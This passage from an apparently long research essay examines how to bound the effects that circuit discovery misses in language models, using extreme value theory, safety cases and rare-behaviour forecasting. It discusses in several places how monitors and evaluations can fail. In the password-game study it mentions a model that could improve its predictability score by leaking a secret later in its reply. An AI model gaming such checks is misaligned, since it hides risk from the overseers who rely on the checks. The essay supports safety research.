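where "estimate" and "true effect" both mean absolute values. If the estimates for 10,000 components sum to 50 and a uniform sample shows that they are too low by 0.001 on average, the estimated total is 60. The noise now depends on how much the errors vary, which may be much less than the effects do. But a false negative has an error about as large as its effect, and a small uniform sample will usually miss it. With no limit on the error for each component, the theorem of Bahadur and Savage applies here too.

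### Using exact measurements to correct the rest

Zhang and colleagues use the same idea when they shift unchecked estimates by the median error of a small pilot sample. They make 256 exact measurements per layer on a single prompt, using some for the pilot sample and the rest to check the largest estimates. Besides the gains on Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and by 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, compared with using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

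Correcting by the median worked better than correcting by the mean on the same pilot measurements in all nine combinations of model and task. The theorem of Bahadur and Savage concerns means, so it does not apply to the median. Zhang and colleagues give a bound under which the median of a pilot of 64 has at least a 95% chance of falling between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of all errors, however heavy their tail.

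The total missed effect, however, depends on the mean error. Suppose attribution patching underestimates 99 components by 0.001 each and one component by 5. Adding the median error of 0.001 to every estimate would make 99 of them exact but raise the estimated total by only 0.1, when the true shortfall is about 5.1.

Attribution patching also tends to misjudge the same component in the same way across prompts. To estimate average effects over many prompts, Zhang and colleagues therefore measure each attention head's effect exactly on some calibration prompts and use the head's mean error there to correct its estimates on other prompts. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% in one model and 79% in another, without any exact measurements on the prompts being analysed. Using the calibration measurements directly as estimates of the average effects gave 6 to 15 times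 as much error.

On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the method increased the error of the average effects by 52%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to selection bias. On each calibration prompt, they measured heads in order of estimated effect, so a head's measurements tended to come from prompts where its estimate was large. For factual completion, they measured only 13–18% of heads on any prompt and left the other heads' estimates unchanged. The method would therefore neither measure a head that attribution patching ranks low on every prompt nor correct its estimate.

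The single-prompt version does give low-ranked components some chance of being tested, because it draws its pilot sample from the whole ranking. In a layer with 14,336 neurons, the largest that Zhang and colleagues tested on Gemma-2-9B, a pilot of 64 has a 0.4% chance of including any particular neuron.

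## Extrapolating from a fitted tail

Random tests alone cannot put an upper bound on the total missed effect, but they might if combined with an assumption about the tail of the distribution. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate floods larger than any on record, provides a fairly mild assumption and ways to fit the tail under it.

### The theorem behind the fit

Suppose we choose a high threshold u and look only at how far values exceed it. In the 1970s, Balkema, de Haan and Pickands showed that for most familiar distributions these excesses approach a single family as u rises, the generalised Pareto distribution:

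P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), for y > 0

Engelke and colleagues compare this result to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of very different data tend towards a normal distribution. The scale σ depends on the threshold, and the shape ξ determines how heavy the tail is. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail index α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the excesses are exponential, and if ξ is negative, no value can exceed u + σ/|ξ|.

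To extrapolate, a researcher estimates σ and ξ from the k values above the threshold in a sample of n. The size that a new value exceeds with probability p is then

x(p) = u + (σ/ξ) · [(k/(np))^ξ − 1]

If the tail is a power law, the Hill estimator is simpler. It uses the (k+1)th-largest value as u and averages the logarithms of the k larger values relative to it:

ξ ≈ (1/k) · [ln(x₁/u) + … + ln(x_k/u)]

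The reciprocal of the Hill estimator is the maximum-likelihood tail index in the procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman. Weissman's matching extrapolation is x(p) = u · (k/(np))^ξ. According to *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026), the Hill estimator varies less in large samples than a maximum-likelihood fit of the generalised Pareto distribution, but it works only for positive ξ.

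### A worked sample

Suppose a circuit leaves out 10,000 components and a researcher measures the effects of 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The 21st-largest effect is 0.020 logits. The 20 larger ones, in thousandths of a logit, are 21, 22, 22, 23, 23, 24, 25, 26, 27, 28, 29, 31, 33, 35, 38, 42, 47, 55, 70 and 120.

The logarithms run from ln(21/20) = 0.05 to ln(120/20) = 1.79 and add up to 9.99. Dividing by 20 gives ξ = 0.50, so the tail index is 2.0. In the sample, 2% of effects exceed 0.020, so about 180 of the 9,000 unmeasured ones should too. The expected number above a size x is

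180 · (0.020/x)²

which falls to 1 at x = 0.27 logits. The largest unmeasured effect is therefore probably two or three times the largest measured one. A generalised Pareto fit by L-moments, a method that matches weighted averages of the data, gives ξ = 0.36 and σ = 0.011, and lowers the estimate to 0.19 logits.

An upper limit has to be higher than either estimate. If α is exactly 2 (ξ = 0.5), there is a 95% chance that none of the 9,000 effects exceeds 1.2 logits. But with only 20 values above the threshold, the 95% interval for ξ runs from 0.28 to 0.72, and at 0.72 the limit would be 7 logits, which is useless if the model's whole logit difference is 4. Measuring 4,000 components and finding the same ξ would narrow the interval and reduce the limit at its upper end to about 2.3 logits.

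### Choosing the threshold

A high threshold leaves few values to fit, and a low one includes ordinary values that do not follow the limiting law. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose the threshold. They recommend keeping at least 20 or so values above it, and a smaller share of the data as the sample grows. The Hill plot, a popular aid, shows the estimated ξ for every k, and the researcher looks for a flat stretch. The curve is about as jagged as a random walk, so a flat stretch is notoriously hard to find by eye.

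They tried most of the methods on summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016, estimating the daily total exceeded in one summer out of 100 on average. The methods that rely on the Hill estimator gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm. Both extremes are absurd, since 41 days in the record exceeded 48.5 mm and only one exceeded 117.6 mm. Generalised Pareto fits gave 108 to 125 mm, even though their thresholds ranged from 14 to 53 mm.

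This is a good argument for the generalised Pareto fit, but estimating a 100-year level from 139 years of data requires hardly any extrapolation. In the worked sample, the researcher must extrapolate from 1,000 components to 9,000 others. Belzile and Davison also found in simulations that the maximum-likelihood fit gets worse when ξ is 0.5 or more, which corresponds to a tail index of 2 or less. They consider such tails rare in practice, but these are the tails for which one missed component matters most.

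Automatic threshold rules can also bias the estimate. Wang simulated growing networks in which the number of connections per node had a known tail index of 3, and used the rule of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman to choose the threshold. The usual 95% interval contained the true index for only 52% of networks with 10,000 nodes and 58% of networks with a million, and the intervals for the larger networks were less than half as wide. The rule tends to choose a threshold at which the bias from an imperfect power law is about as large as the random error, so more data shrinks both together and the bias does not become negligible. For one real network of coauthors, the estimated index was 3.0 or 6.0 depending on which thresholds the search allowed.

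Wang's correction raised the coverage at a million nodes to 92%, but it uses the exact rule by which the simulated networks grow, and nobody has such a rule for component effects. Some of the bias arises because connections are counted in whole numbers. Component effects aren't, so they should avoid that part of the bias, but they may approach a power law just as slowly as the connection counts do.

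### Upward and downward extrapolation

The worked sample is a case of upward extrapolation. The measured components are a random sample, and the fit estimates how much larger the unmeasured effects may be. Extreme value theory was developed for this task.

A circuit search usually poses a different problem, because the measured components are those at the top of a ranking. If the ranking is correct, all the unmeasured effects lie below the threshold, and the theorem describes only the effects above it. Suppose the 100 largest effects are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 0.01. The other 9,900 could continue the same curve and add up to 4.6, all be zero, or all be just under 0.01 and add up to almost 99. The Hill estimate from the top 100 is practically the same in all three cases.

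The fit is no more helpful if the ranking is wrong. A false negative is then a large value missing from the range the researcher fitted. Removing the largest of these 100 effects lowers the estimate of ξ by about 4%, well within its standard error of 10%, so the researcher would not be able to tell from the remaining 99 that anything was missing.

Oil exploration involves a similar downward extrapolation, because companies tend to find giant fields first. *Forecasting future oil production in Norway and the UK* (2014) reports that the size distribution of known fields flattens at the small end, probably because many small fields are still undiscovered. It warns that extrapolations may therefore greatly underestimate the total oil in small fields.

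*Improved Inference for Respondent-Driven Sampling Data with Application to HIV Prevalence Estimation* (2010) summarises a partial remedy from geology. Geologists model discovery as a series of draws in which each remaining field's chance of being drawn is proportional to its size, and use this model to infer the total size of the undiscovered fields. A ranking by attribution patching does not fit the model, because a head with saturated attention gets a low estimate every time the calculation is repeated on the same prompts and so has zero chance of discovery, however large its effect.

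### Five premises for a limit on missed effects

The argument that a fitted tail limits the missed effects needs these premises:

1. Above some threshold, one generalised Pareto distribution describes the effects, all the way up to the largest unexamined one.
2. The measured components are a random sample, or the researcher knows each component's chance of selection and can correct for it.
3. The effects depend on each other only weakly.
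4. The measured effects are accurate.
5. Effects are additive.

The first four give a limit on the largest missed effect. If ξ is below 1, they also give an estimate of the total, because the average effect above the threshold is then u + σ/(1 − ξ). In the worked sample this average is 0.037 logits, so the roughly 180 unmeasured effects above the threshold add up to about 7 logits. If ξ is 1 or more, the fitted distribution has no finite mean, so the fit can't be used to estimate the total. Only the joint missed effect requires additivity.

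### Is the tail stable?

If effects have a cutoff or follow a log-normal distribution, a power law fitted to moderately large effects overstates the largest ones, so the limit is higher than necessary but still valid. The limit may be too low if the tail becomes heavier beyond the data. Suppose ten of the 10,000 components belong to a specialised mechanism and have far larger effects than the rest. A random sample of 1,000 has a 35% chance of containing none of them, and the fit would then describe only the other 9,990.

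There are no fits to component effects to draw on, so the nearest evidence comes from fits to the weight matrices of neural networks. These fits use a matrix's singular values (how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions) or the squares of those values. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, looked for flat stretches in Hill plots of several image classifiers and mostly found none. In one layer of VGG19, the estimated exponent was about 1 for moderately large values but about 2 for the largest. In a wider set of eight cases, a formal test rejected a power law in six.

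Fitted exponents also vary for reasons unrelated to the quantity of interest. *SETOL* (2025) and *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) report that the fitted exponent depends on the ratio of a matrix's rows to its columns. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) compares copies of a small image classifier trained with different batch sizes (the number of examples per training step). All the copies fitted the training data closely, but some had heavier tails than others. An exponent fitted to one network is therefore a poor estimate of the exponent for another.

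*Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) has an example closer to the ten specialised components. It studies how the features of image networks vary across 50,000 training images, and fits a power law to the eigenvalues ranked 11th to 200th. It leaves out the top ten because in trained networks they mainly reflect the ten image classes in the data and would dominate the fit. That makes sense for describing the bulk of the spectrum, but a circuit researcher wants a limit on unusually large values like the ones this fit excludes.

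None of these quantities is a component effect, so they are evidence only that tail fits in neural networks are often fragile. The best available approach is to fit each layer and each type of component separately, repeat the fit at several thresholds, and use the highest resulting limit. Sample size also needs checking. In *Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons*, Dong and Hu (2016) found that conclusions about how strongly an image classifier's neurons respond to pictures could change substantially when they went from hundreds of neurons and images to thousands.

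### Selection, dependence and measurement error

If the researcher sampled some components more often than others, weighting can correct the Hill estimator:

ξ ≈ Σ (1/πᵢ) · ln(xᵢ/u) / Σ (1/πᵢ), summed over the sampled effects above u

Here πᵢ is the probability that component i is selected. It must be known and greater than zero, as for the estimator in *Unequal-probability distributional balance and the Horvitz-Thompson estimator* (2026). A list of top-ranked components does not meet this requirement, because components below the cutoff had no chance of selection. Weighting cannot correct for this, so the researcher has to add a random sample.

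Zong, Zhu and Zou (2018), in *Improved Horvitz-Thompson Estimator in Survey Sampling*, stabilise weighted estimates by raising every inclusion probability π below some minimum to that minimum. This reduces the variance but adds a small bias. For a total of absolute effects, the bias is always downward, because a higher π means a lower weight. It mainly affects components with low estimates, such as false negatives. A downward bias may be acceptable in an estimate, but it can make an upper limit too low.

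Dependence between components is less of a problem when a researcher draws them at random from a fixed network, because the draw supplies the randomness that the theory requires. It is more of a problem when the researcher samples in clusters, such as 20 heads at 50 token positions each. Analysts of rainfall and river levels used to handle clusters by keeping only the highest value in each, and a circuit researcher could likewise keep each head's largest effect. This is enough to estimate the largest missed effect, but not the total missed effect. Dependence can also make the standard intervals too wide. In one of Wang's growth models, the estimate had half the variance it would have with independent draws.

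Measurement errors can make the limit too low. Suppose most components have no effect, but sampling a limited number of prompts adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.010 logits. About 46 of 1,000 such components would then appear to have an absolute effect above 0.020, more than twice as many as the 20 values in the worked sample. Normal errors are rarely much larger than 0.020, so the tail would look lighter than it is.

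A more exact measurement method does not remove this error, because exact effects also vary from prompt to prompt, as Méloux and colleagues found. The remedy is to use more prompts and set the threshold at several standard errors.

### From separate effects to the joint effect

The assumption that component effects are additive is the hardest to fix, because a tail fitted to the effects of individual components leaves out joint effects, such as those of the OR gates that Chen and colleagues describe.

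Zhang and colleagues give a rough indication of how much attention heads interact. In Qwen3-8B on IOI, they compared the second derivatives that link a head to other heads with the head's own second derivative. The median ratio was 5.8 for a set of 32 heads and 77.2 for all 1,152. The ratio rises partly because a larger set has more pairs, but if all interactions were about equally strong, it would have grown roughly 6-fold rather than 13-fold. These derivatives describe small changes around the clean prompt, so they do not measure the joint effect of a full ablation.

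One could also ablate random groups of components and fit a tail to the group effects. That would capture interactions within groups of the chosen size, but not those that appear only when thousands of components are ablated. A faithfulness test directly measures the joint effect of everything outside the circuit, so it is better than any extrapolation for estimating that effect.

### An earlier extreme-value bound

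No published work appears to fit a tail to component effects to put an upper bound on what a circuit search missed, so the method is only a proposal. The most closely related work may be *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025), which applies extreme value theory to groups of data points that strongly influence a statistical result. It tests whether the influence of a group already found is larger than expected by chance, but does not estimate the influence of groups that haven't been found.

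Extreme value theory has been used before to bound an unobserved quantity in a neural network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score for how much an image can change before a classifier gives a different answer. The change needed is at least the classifier's lead for its current answer divided by the steepest gradient of that lead anywhere nearby. To estimate the steepest gradient, CLEVER computes gradients at random nearby points, keeps the largest from each batch, and fits an extreme-value distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. It uses the fitted upper end as its estimate.

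Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Some networks have gradients that give little indication of how the output changes over a larger distance. CLEVER then underestimates the steepest gradient and so overestimates the network's robustness. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, responded with a version for networks that transform their input with a step that has no usable gradient. This version replaces that step with a differentiable approximation when computing gradients.

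That solves the problem when someone knows which step hides the gradient. Attribution patching fails in a similar way when attention is saturated, and fitting a tail to its estimates would repeat CLEVER's mistake. Fitting to exact effects avoids this error, but the result is still an estimate that depends on the sample.

### An experiment on fully measured layers

The proposal can be tested on any set of components small enough to measure completely. Zhang and colleagues have already done the compute-intensive part, measuring the exact effect of every neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B (14,336 neurons per layer) as a reference for their corrections. They used 100 prompts for each of three tasks. One layer takes 53 to 125 seconds per prompt, depending on the task, so repeating all the measurements would take about 21 hours on one GPU.

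The test could run as follows:

1. Average each neuron's effect over half the prompts, and keep the other half to check how much noise the averages contain.
2. Reveal a random 1,000 neurons in a layer and hide the other 13,336.
3. Fit the tail with a threshold rule fixed in advance, and compute a 95% upper limit on the largest hidden effect and on the hidden total.
4. Compare both limits with the true values, and repeat with new random samples, other layers and other tasks.
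5. Repeat the fit with the top 1,000 neurons by attribution patching in place of the random ones.

Step 5 would show how badly the method performs on the data that a circuit search normally produces. The test should include attention heads, because attribution patching was accurate to within 2% on average for these neurons and so produces few false negatives among them. Zhang and colleagues also measured every head in two other models.

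A thousand random samples from one layer are not independent tests of the limit, because the largest neuron is the same each time and is missing from 93% of them. The limit will tend to hold in nearly all of these samples or in very few. Showing with 95% confidence that the limit fails less than 5% of the time would take about 59 independent sets of components with no failures. The three layers and three tasks in Gemma give only nine sets, and those are related.

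The limit should also be low enough to be worth computing. A natural comparison is the random-subset diagnostic of Kramár and colleagues, using the same number of model runs. That diagnostic needs additivity to put an upper limit on the largest missed effect. The fitted tail does not, but it gives no information about any particular component outside the sample.

A final variation would add one artificial component to the data and increase its effect until the limit fails. In the worked sample, the limit is 1.2 logits if α is exactly 2, so an added effect of 1.3 logits would be enough. Nine out of ten samples would not include the added component.

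## From missed components to claims about dangerous behaviour

A limit on missed effects matters for safety only if it supports a claim about what the model will do. AI companies make such claims in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe to deploy in a given environment. Anthropic committed to making a safety case for future models above a certain capability level. It would identify the main risks from a model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the first such case from a leading AI company, a 60-page report on Claude Opus 4 that took six months and covered nine representative routes to catastrophic harm.

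A safety case that relied on a circuit would need roughly this argument:

1. On the test prompts, everything outside the circuit has an influence below some limit.
2. The same limit holds for the prompts that the model will receive in deployment.
3. An influence below that limit cannot produce the harmful behaviour.

It would also have to show that the circuit alone doesn't produce the behaviour, because a limit on missed effects restricts only how far the model's behaviour can differ from the circuit's.

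### An effect on one prompt in 10,000

Most limits on missed effects apply to averages over prompts. Suppose a component outside the circuit adds 8 logits to a harmful answer on one prompt in 10,000 and does nothing on the others. Its average effect is 0.0008 logits, so almost any test based on averages would miss it. But on the prompts where it acts, it multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e^8, or about 3,000, which would raise a probability of 0.1% to 75%. A deployment with a billion prompts a day would include about 100,000 such prompts daily.

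Kramár and colleagues saw a milder version of this in components that responded to only one name. They note that whether such components should get little weight depends on the researcher's goal. Giving them little weight makes sense for explaining typical behaviour, but a safety case has to rule out rare behaviour too.

A limit on a component's average absolute effect also limits how often its effect can be large. If the average over deployment prompts is at most 0.001 logits, Markov's inequality implies that the effect can reach 8 logits on at most 0.001/8 of prompts, or one in 8,000. To guarantee fewer than one such prompt in a billion, the average would have to be below 8 billionths of a logit, which is less than the rounding error of a typical logit in 32-bit arithmetic.

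Recording each component's largest effect instead of its average avoids this problem, but only if the test set contains a prompt on which the component acts. In the example, a random test set needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of containing such a prompt. Measuring 10,000 components on every prompt would take 300 million runs. The random-subset diagnostic can also easily miss effects on rare prompts.

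### Prompts unlike the test prompts

More random prompts help only if they come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. A component that is inactive on both the test prompt and its reference prompt has a measured effect of exactly zero, whatever it would do on other prompts. Even within IOI, the circuit did worst on prompts with romantic objects, which a test set could easily have lacked.

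A similar objection applies to an earlier proposal for a safety case. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components* introduces three candidate arguments by Roger Grosse of Anthropic, one of which uses mechanistic interpretability. (ASL-4 is one of the company's AI safety levels.) Grosse wrote that none of the three fully addresses the risk of sabotage. In the interpretability sketch, the company would identify "features of high concern", such as an intent to carry out a harmful plan, and withdraw the model if they activated more than a handful of times in deployment. In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asks how anyone would find these features, since automated interpretation methods need examples of activation and the features must almost never activate on benign outputs.

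An effect-based search has the same difficulty. The researcher could try to write prompts that activate such a component, but would first need some idea of what it responds to.

### When a small influence changes the output

Even if a limit on the missed components' influence held for every deployment prompt, a small influence could matter when two outputs are nearly tied. Suppose a model always chooses the token with the highest logit, and the first word of a refusal leads the first word of a harmful answer by 0.01 logits. An influence of 0.02 logits towards the harmful answer reverses the choice, and the first word can determine the rest of the reply. If refusal leads by less than 0.2 logits on 1% of prompts, with the leads spread evenly over that range, the same influence changes the choice on one prompt in 1,000.

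Ties matter less when the model samples its output at random according to the probabilities. At an exact tie between two options, an influence of 0.02 logits raises the probability of the harmful one only from 50% to 50.5%. More generally, if everything outside the circuit can shift the log-odds of a harmful choice by at most B on a given prompt, then

odds in the full model ≤ e^B × odds in the circuit alone

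With B = 0.1, the odds rise by at most 10.5%. If the circuit alone would make the harmful choice once in a billion prompts, the model would make it at most about 1.1 times in a billion. This would be a strong guarantee, but it requires a limit on the joint effect of the missed components on every prompt, and it covers only a single choice between two options. Over a reply of 200 tokens, changes of 0.1 in the log probability of each token could add up to 20, which would multiply the reply's probability by 485 million. Many of the changes would probably cancel, but a safety case could not assume that they do.

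### The tail across prompts

A tail index for components describes how unequal their average effects across prompts are, so it can be unremarkable even if the model behaves dangerously on a few prompts. For example, if 1,000 components each add 0.008 logits to a harmful answer on the same one prompt out of 10,000, and their effects are additive, they add 8 logits in total on that prompt. No component has a large effect on any prompt, so there is no heavy tail across components, but the model is as dangerous as if one component had added all 8 logits.

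Someone who wants to know how often a model will fail can therefore study the tail across prompts directly, by measuring the whole model's behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small evaluation set to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt in a much larger deployment will be. Their starting point is that a prompt that produces no harmful output in a test may still have a small probability p of producing one, which they call its elicitation probability. Their Gumbel-tail method has five steps:

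1. Estimate p for each evaluation prompt.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one prompt in n should exceed, which is −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert this score back to a probability.

(The published formula in step 4 has −b instead of +b, which does not follow from the line.)

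Using the straight line means assuming that the scores have an exponential tail (ξ = 0 in a generalised Pareto fit), so −ln p for the riskiest of n prompts falls as a power of n. Suppose −ln p is 16 for the riskiest of 100 prompts and 8 for the riskiest of 1,000, so that it halves with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The elicitation probabilities are then about 1 in 9 million and 1 in 3,000, and an evaluation that sampled one output per prompt would almost certainly find nothing. Extending the line gives a predicted probability of 1.8% for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and 14% for the riskiest of 100,000.

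Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Claude models, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they usually took p to be the probability of one particular harmful answer or keyword. They also used multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power, and varied the system prompt, which sets the model's role. The table compares their forecasts with those of a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores, or equivalently a log-normal distribution to −ln p.

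| Forecast | Gumbel-tail: average error in orders of magnitude | Log-normal: average error in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability (substances) | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a risk threshold (substances, from 1,000 prompts) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (substances, from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned answer | 1.05 | 4.10 |

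The results support fitting only the highest scores, but the forecasts are far from precise. The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. For the highest elicitation probability, the Gumbel-tail forecast was within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal baseline did so in 72%.

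The tests extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation set, and the evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

### Rare kinds of prompt and rare outputs

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the Gumbel-tail forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They scored each prompt by the probability that the model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

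Schwarzer and Niekum prove that the forecast can be too low if the tail of the scores is heavier than exponential, or if the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of prompt that occurs in deployment. In the second case, the line describes only the common prompts. If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no other way of extrapolating from the common prompts would work either. They also prove that two prompt distributions can be arbitrarily close by standard measures and still have very different highest scores, if the deployment is large enough. A small measured difference between test and deployment prompts therefore does not guarantee that a limit found in testing will hold in deployment.

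To fix this, they fine-tune the model itself to reduce the forecast's error, repeatedly splitting a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. In a game where the model must keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold on new passwords, compared with less than 6-fold for training that only reduced the risk. In a grid-world navigation task, it reduced the error 14-fold, but ordinary training for higher reward did just as well (15-fold).

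A model can become more predictable by becoming worse: in one run without safeguards, the forecast improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore blocks the gradient for a prompt whenever following it would raise that prompt's risk. Schwarzer and Niekum also recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training, since a model could learn to score well by leaking the password later in its reply. In a check of 8,064 longer replies, the original 4-billion-parameter model leaked the password in 388 and the trained model in none.

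A third tail is in the distribution of outputs for a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

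Sampling 10,000 answers for every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its residual stream, sample k answers from that version, and correct for the change:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) · Σ (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version), summed over the harmful answers

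This resembles the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It has a similar weakness, because it can miss harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely gives.

The estimates were very sensitive to wording. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million for "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" and 19% for "How can xenophobic beliefs be most potently spread?" A component could easily seem unimportant with one wording and matter with the other, so a limit based on a single wording would be of little use.

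Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. However, they split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so most of the original requests probably had versions in both groups. This makes the test easier than predicting the worst case for new requests.

### What a circuit could add

These methods measure the behaviour of the whole model, so they include the effects of any components that a circuit search might have missed. They don't assume that component effects are additive or require a choice of ablation. Estimating how often a model will fail on prompts like those in the evaluation set doesn't require a circuit.

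A circuit could help with the assumption that the evaluation set contains the riskiest kinds of prompt. If a researcher knows which components promote the harmful answer on the riskiest evaluation prompts, they could search a large collection of text for other prompts that activate those components and add them to the evaluation. This would extend the evaluation to unfamiliar prompts that act through known components, but not to prompts that act through unknown ones.

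A researcher could also apply tail methods to the circuit's errors, where each error is the joint effect of everything the circuit misses on one prompt. With a fixed ablation, measuring an error takes only two runs, one of the full model and one of the circuit alone. A generalised Pareto fit to the largest errors would then forecast the largest error among, say, a million prompts. That is much closer to what a safety case needs than a limit on the average effect of any single component. The forecast would still fail if the test set lacked a rare kind of prompt. But researchers could keep comparing the two runs in deployment, where an unusually large difference would be a warning that the model was relying on something outside the circuit.

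### Guarantees that assume no tail

Another approach is to prove that a circuit matches the network on every input in some region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a circuit C of a network G as robust if

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the region

where f_C and f_G are the outputs of the circuit and the network, and the region consists of small continuous changes around a few chosen inputs. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. A verification program then computes a limit on the difference between the two outputs over the whole region. This limits the joint missed effect on every input there, with no sampling, fitted tail or assumption of additivity. They also certify circuits for every set of values that the missing components could take on inputs in a region, so that the result doesn't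 depend on one arbitrary replacement.

The experiments used four small image networks. For each circuit, Hadad and colleagues chose three images and removed components one by one as long as the remaining circuit passed the test. The table compares circuits tested only on the images with circuits proved robust over the region around them.

| Task | Components in the network | Average circuit size, tested on samples | Average circuit size, proved | Sample-tested circuits that were robust | Average time to find a proved circuit |
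|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

On average, adding at most about three components turned a circuit that often failed near the tested images into one proven to work there. This is encouraging for circuit research, but the TaxiNet circuits contain nearly the whole network, and Chinchilla 70B is almost seven million times as large as the digit network, which has 10,479 parameters. Text is a further obstacle because prompts are discrete. A small region around one prompt's numerical representation may contain no other prompts, while the regions that matter for safety would have to include rewordings and completely different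 requests.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a different guarantee for larger networks, including GPT-2 small, the vision transformer ViT-B/16 and the image networks ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. They run a discovery method on 1,000 random subsets of the data and keep only components that it includes consistently. If it neither includes nor excludes a component consistently enough, they leave the component out of the circuit without certifying the decision. With 99.9% confidence, each certified decision stays the same if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

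r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln(p)⌋

Here p is the probability of deleting each example from a subset, and τ is the consistency required. The default for images is p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. With larger data sets, r reached 59.

The resulting circuits were smaller than uncertified ones and at least as accurate, with up to 80% fewer edges on the language tasks. But the guarantee covers the circuit's stability and doesn't limit what the circuit leaves out. If attribution patching underestimates a component's effect on every prompt, a search that relies on those estimates will exclude the component on nearly every subset of prompts, and the procedure will certify the exclusion. If a component matters on only a few prompts, its inclusion may depend on whether those prompts are in the subset, so the procedure is likely to drop it. Anani and colleagues regard such unstable components as often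 spurious, which is reasonable when describing what a network normally does, but for a safety case they may be the components that matter most. Anani and colleagues also warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

### Whether partial explanations are enough

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of this incompleteness matters. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explains why the Google DeepMind interpretability team stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team now measures its progress on tasks that stand in for concrete safety goals. For example, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness that it is being tested, in which adding a vector to the activations worked better than more complex methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post about the same change, recommends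 starting with the simplest methods and developing new ones only when those fail.

On this view, the lack of a limit on missed effects is a reason not to rest a safety case on a circuit alone, but circuits can still be useful. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that we need a portfolio of methods, each meant to increase our confidence that a system is safe. Such a portfolio is most convincing if its methods fail in different situations. For example, a circuit analysis and a behavioural forecast that use the same test prompts could miss the same rare kind of prompt.

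Critics worry about what researchers give up when they stop trying to understand the whole model. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that the field should commit either to understanding the model or to improving a metric. He also warns that a tool that puts a model's internal states into words can describe thoughts the model never had. One comment on the DeepMind post defends basic research because almost nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will prove useful. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, which they treat as one methodology among many.

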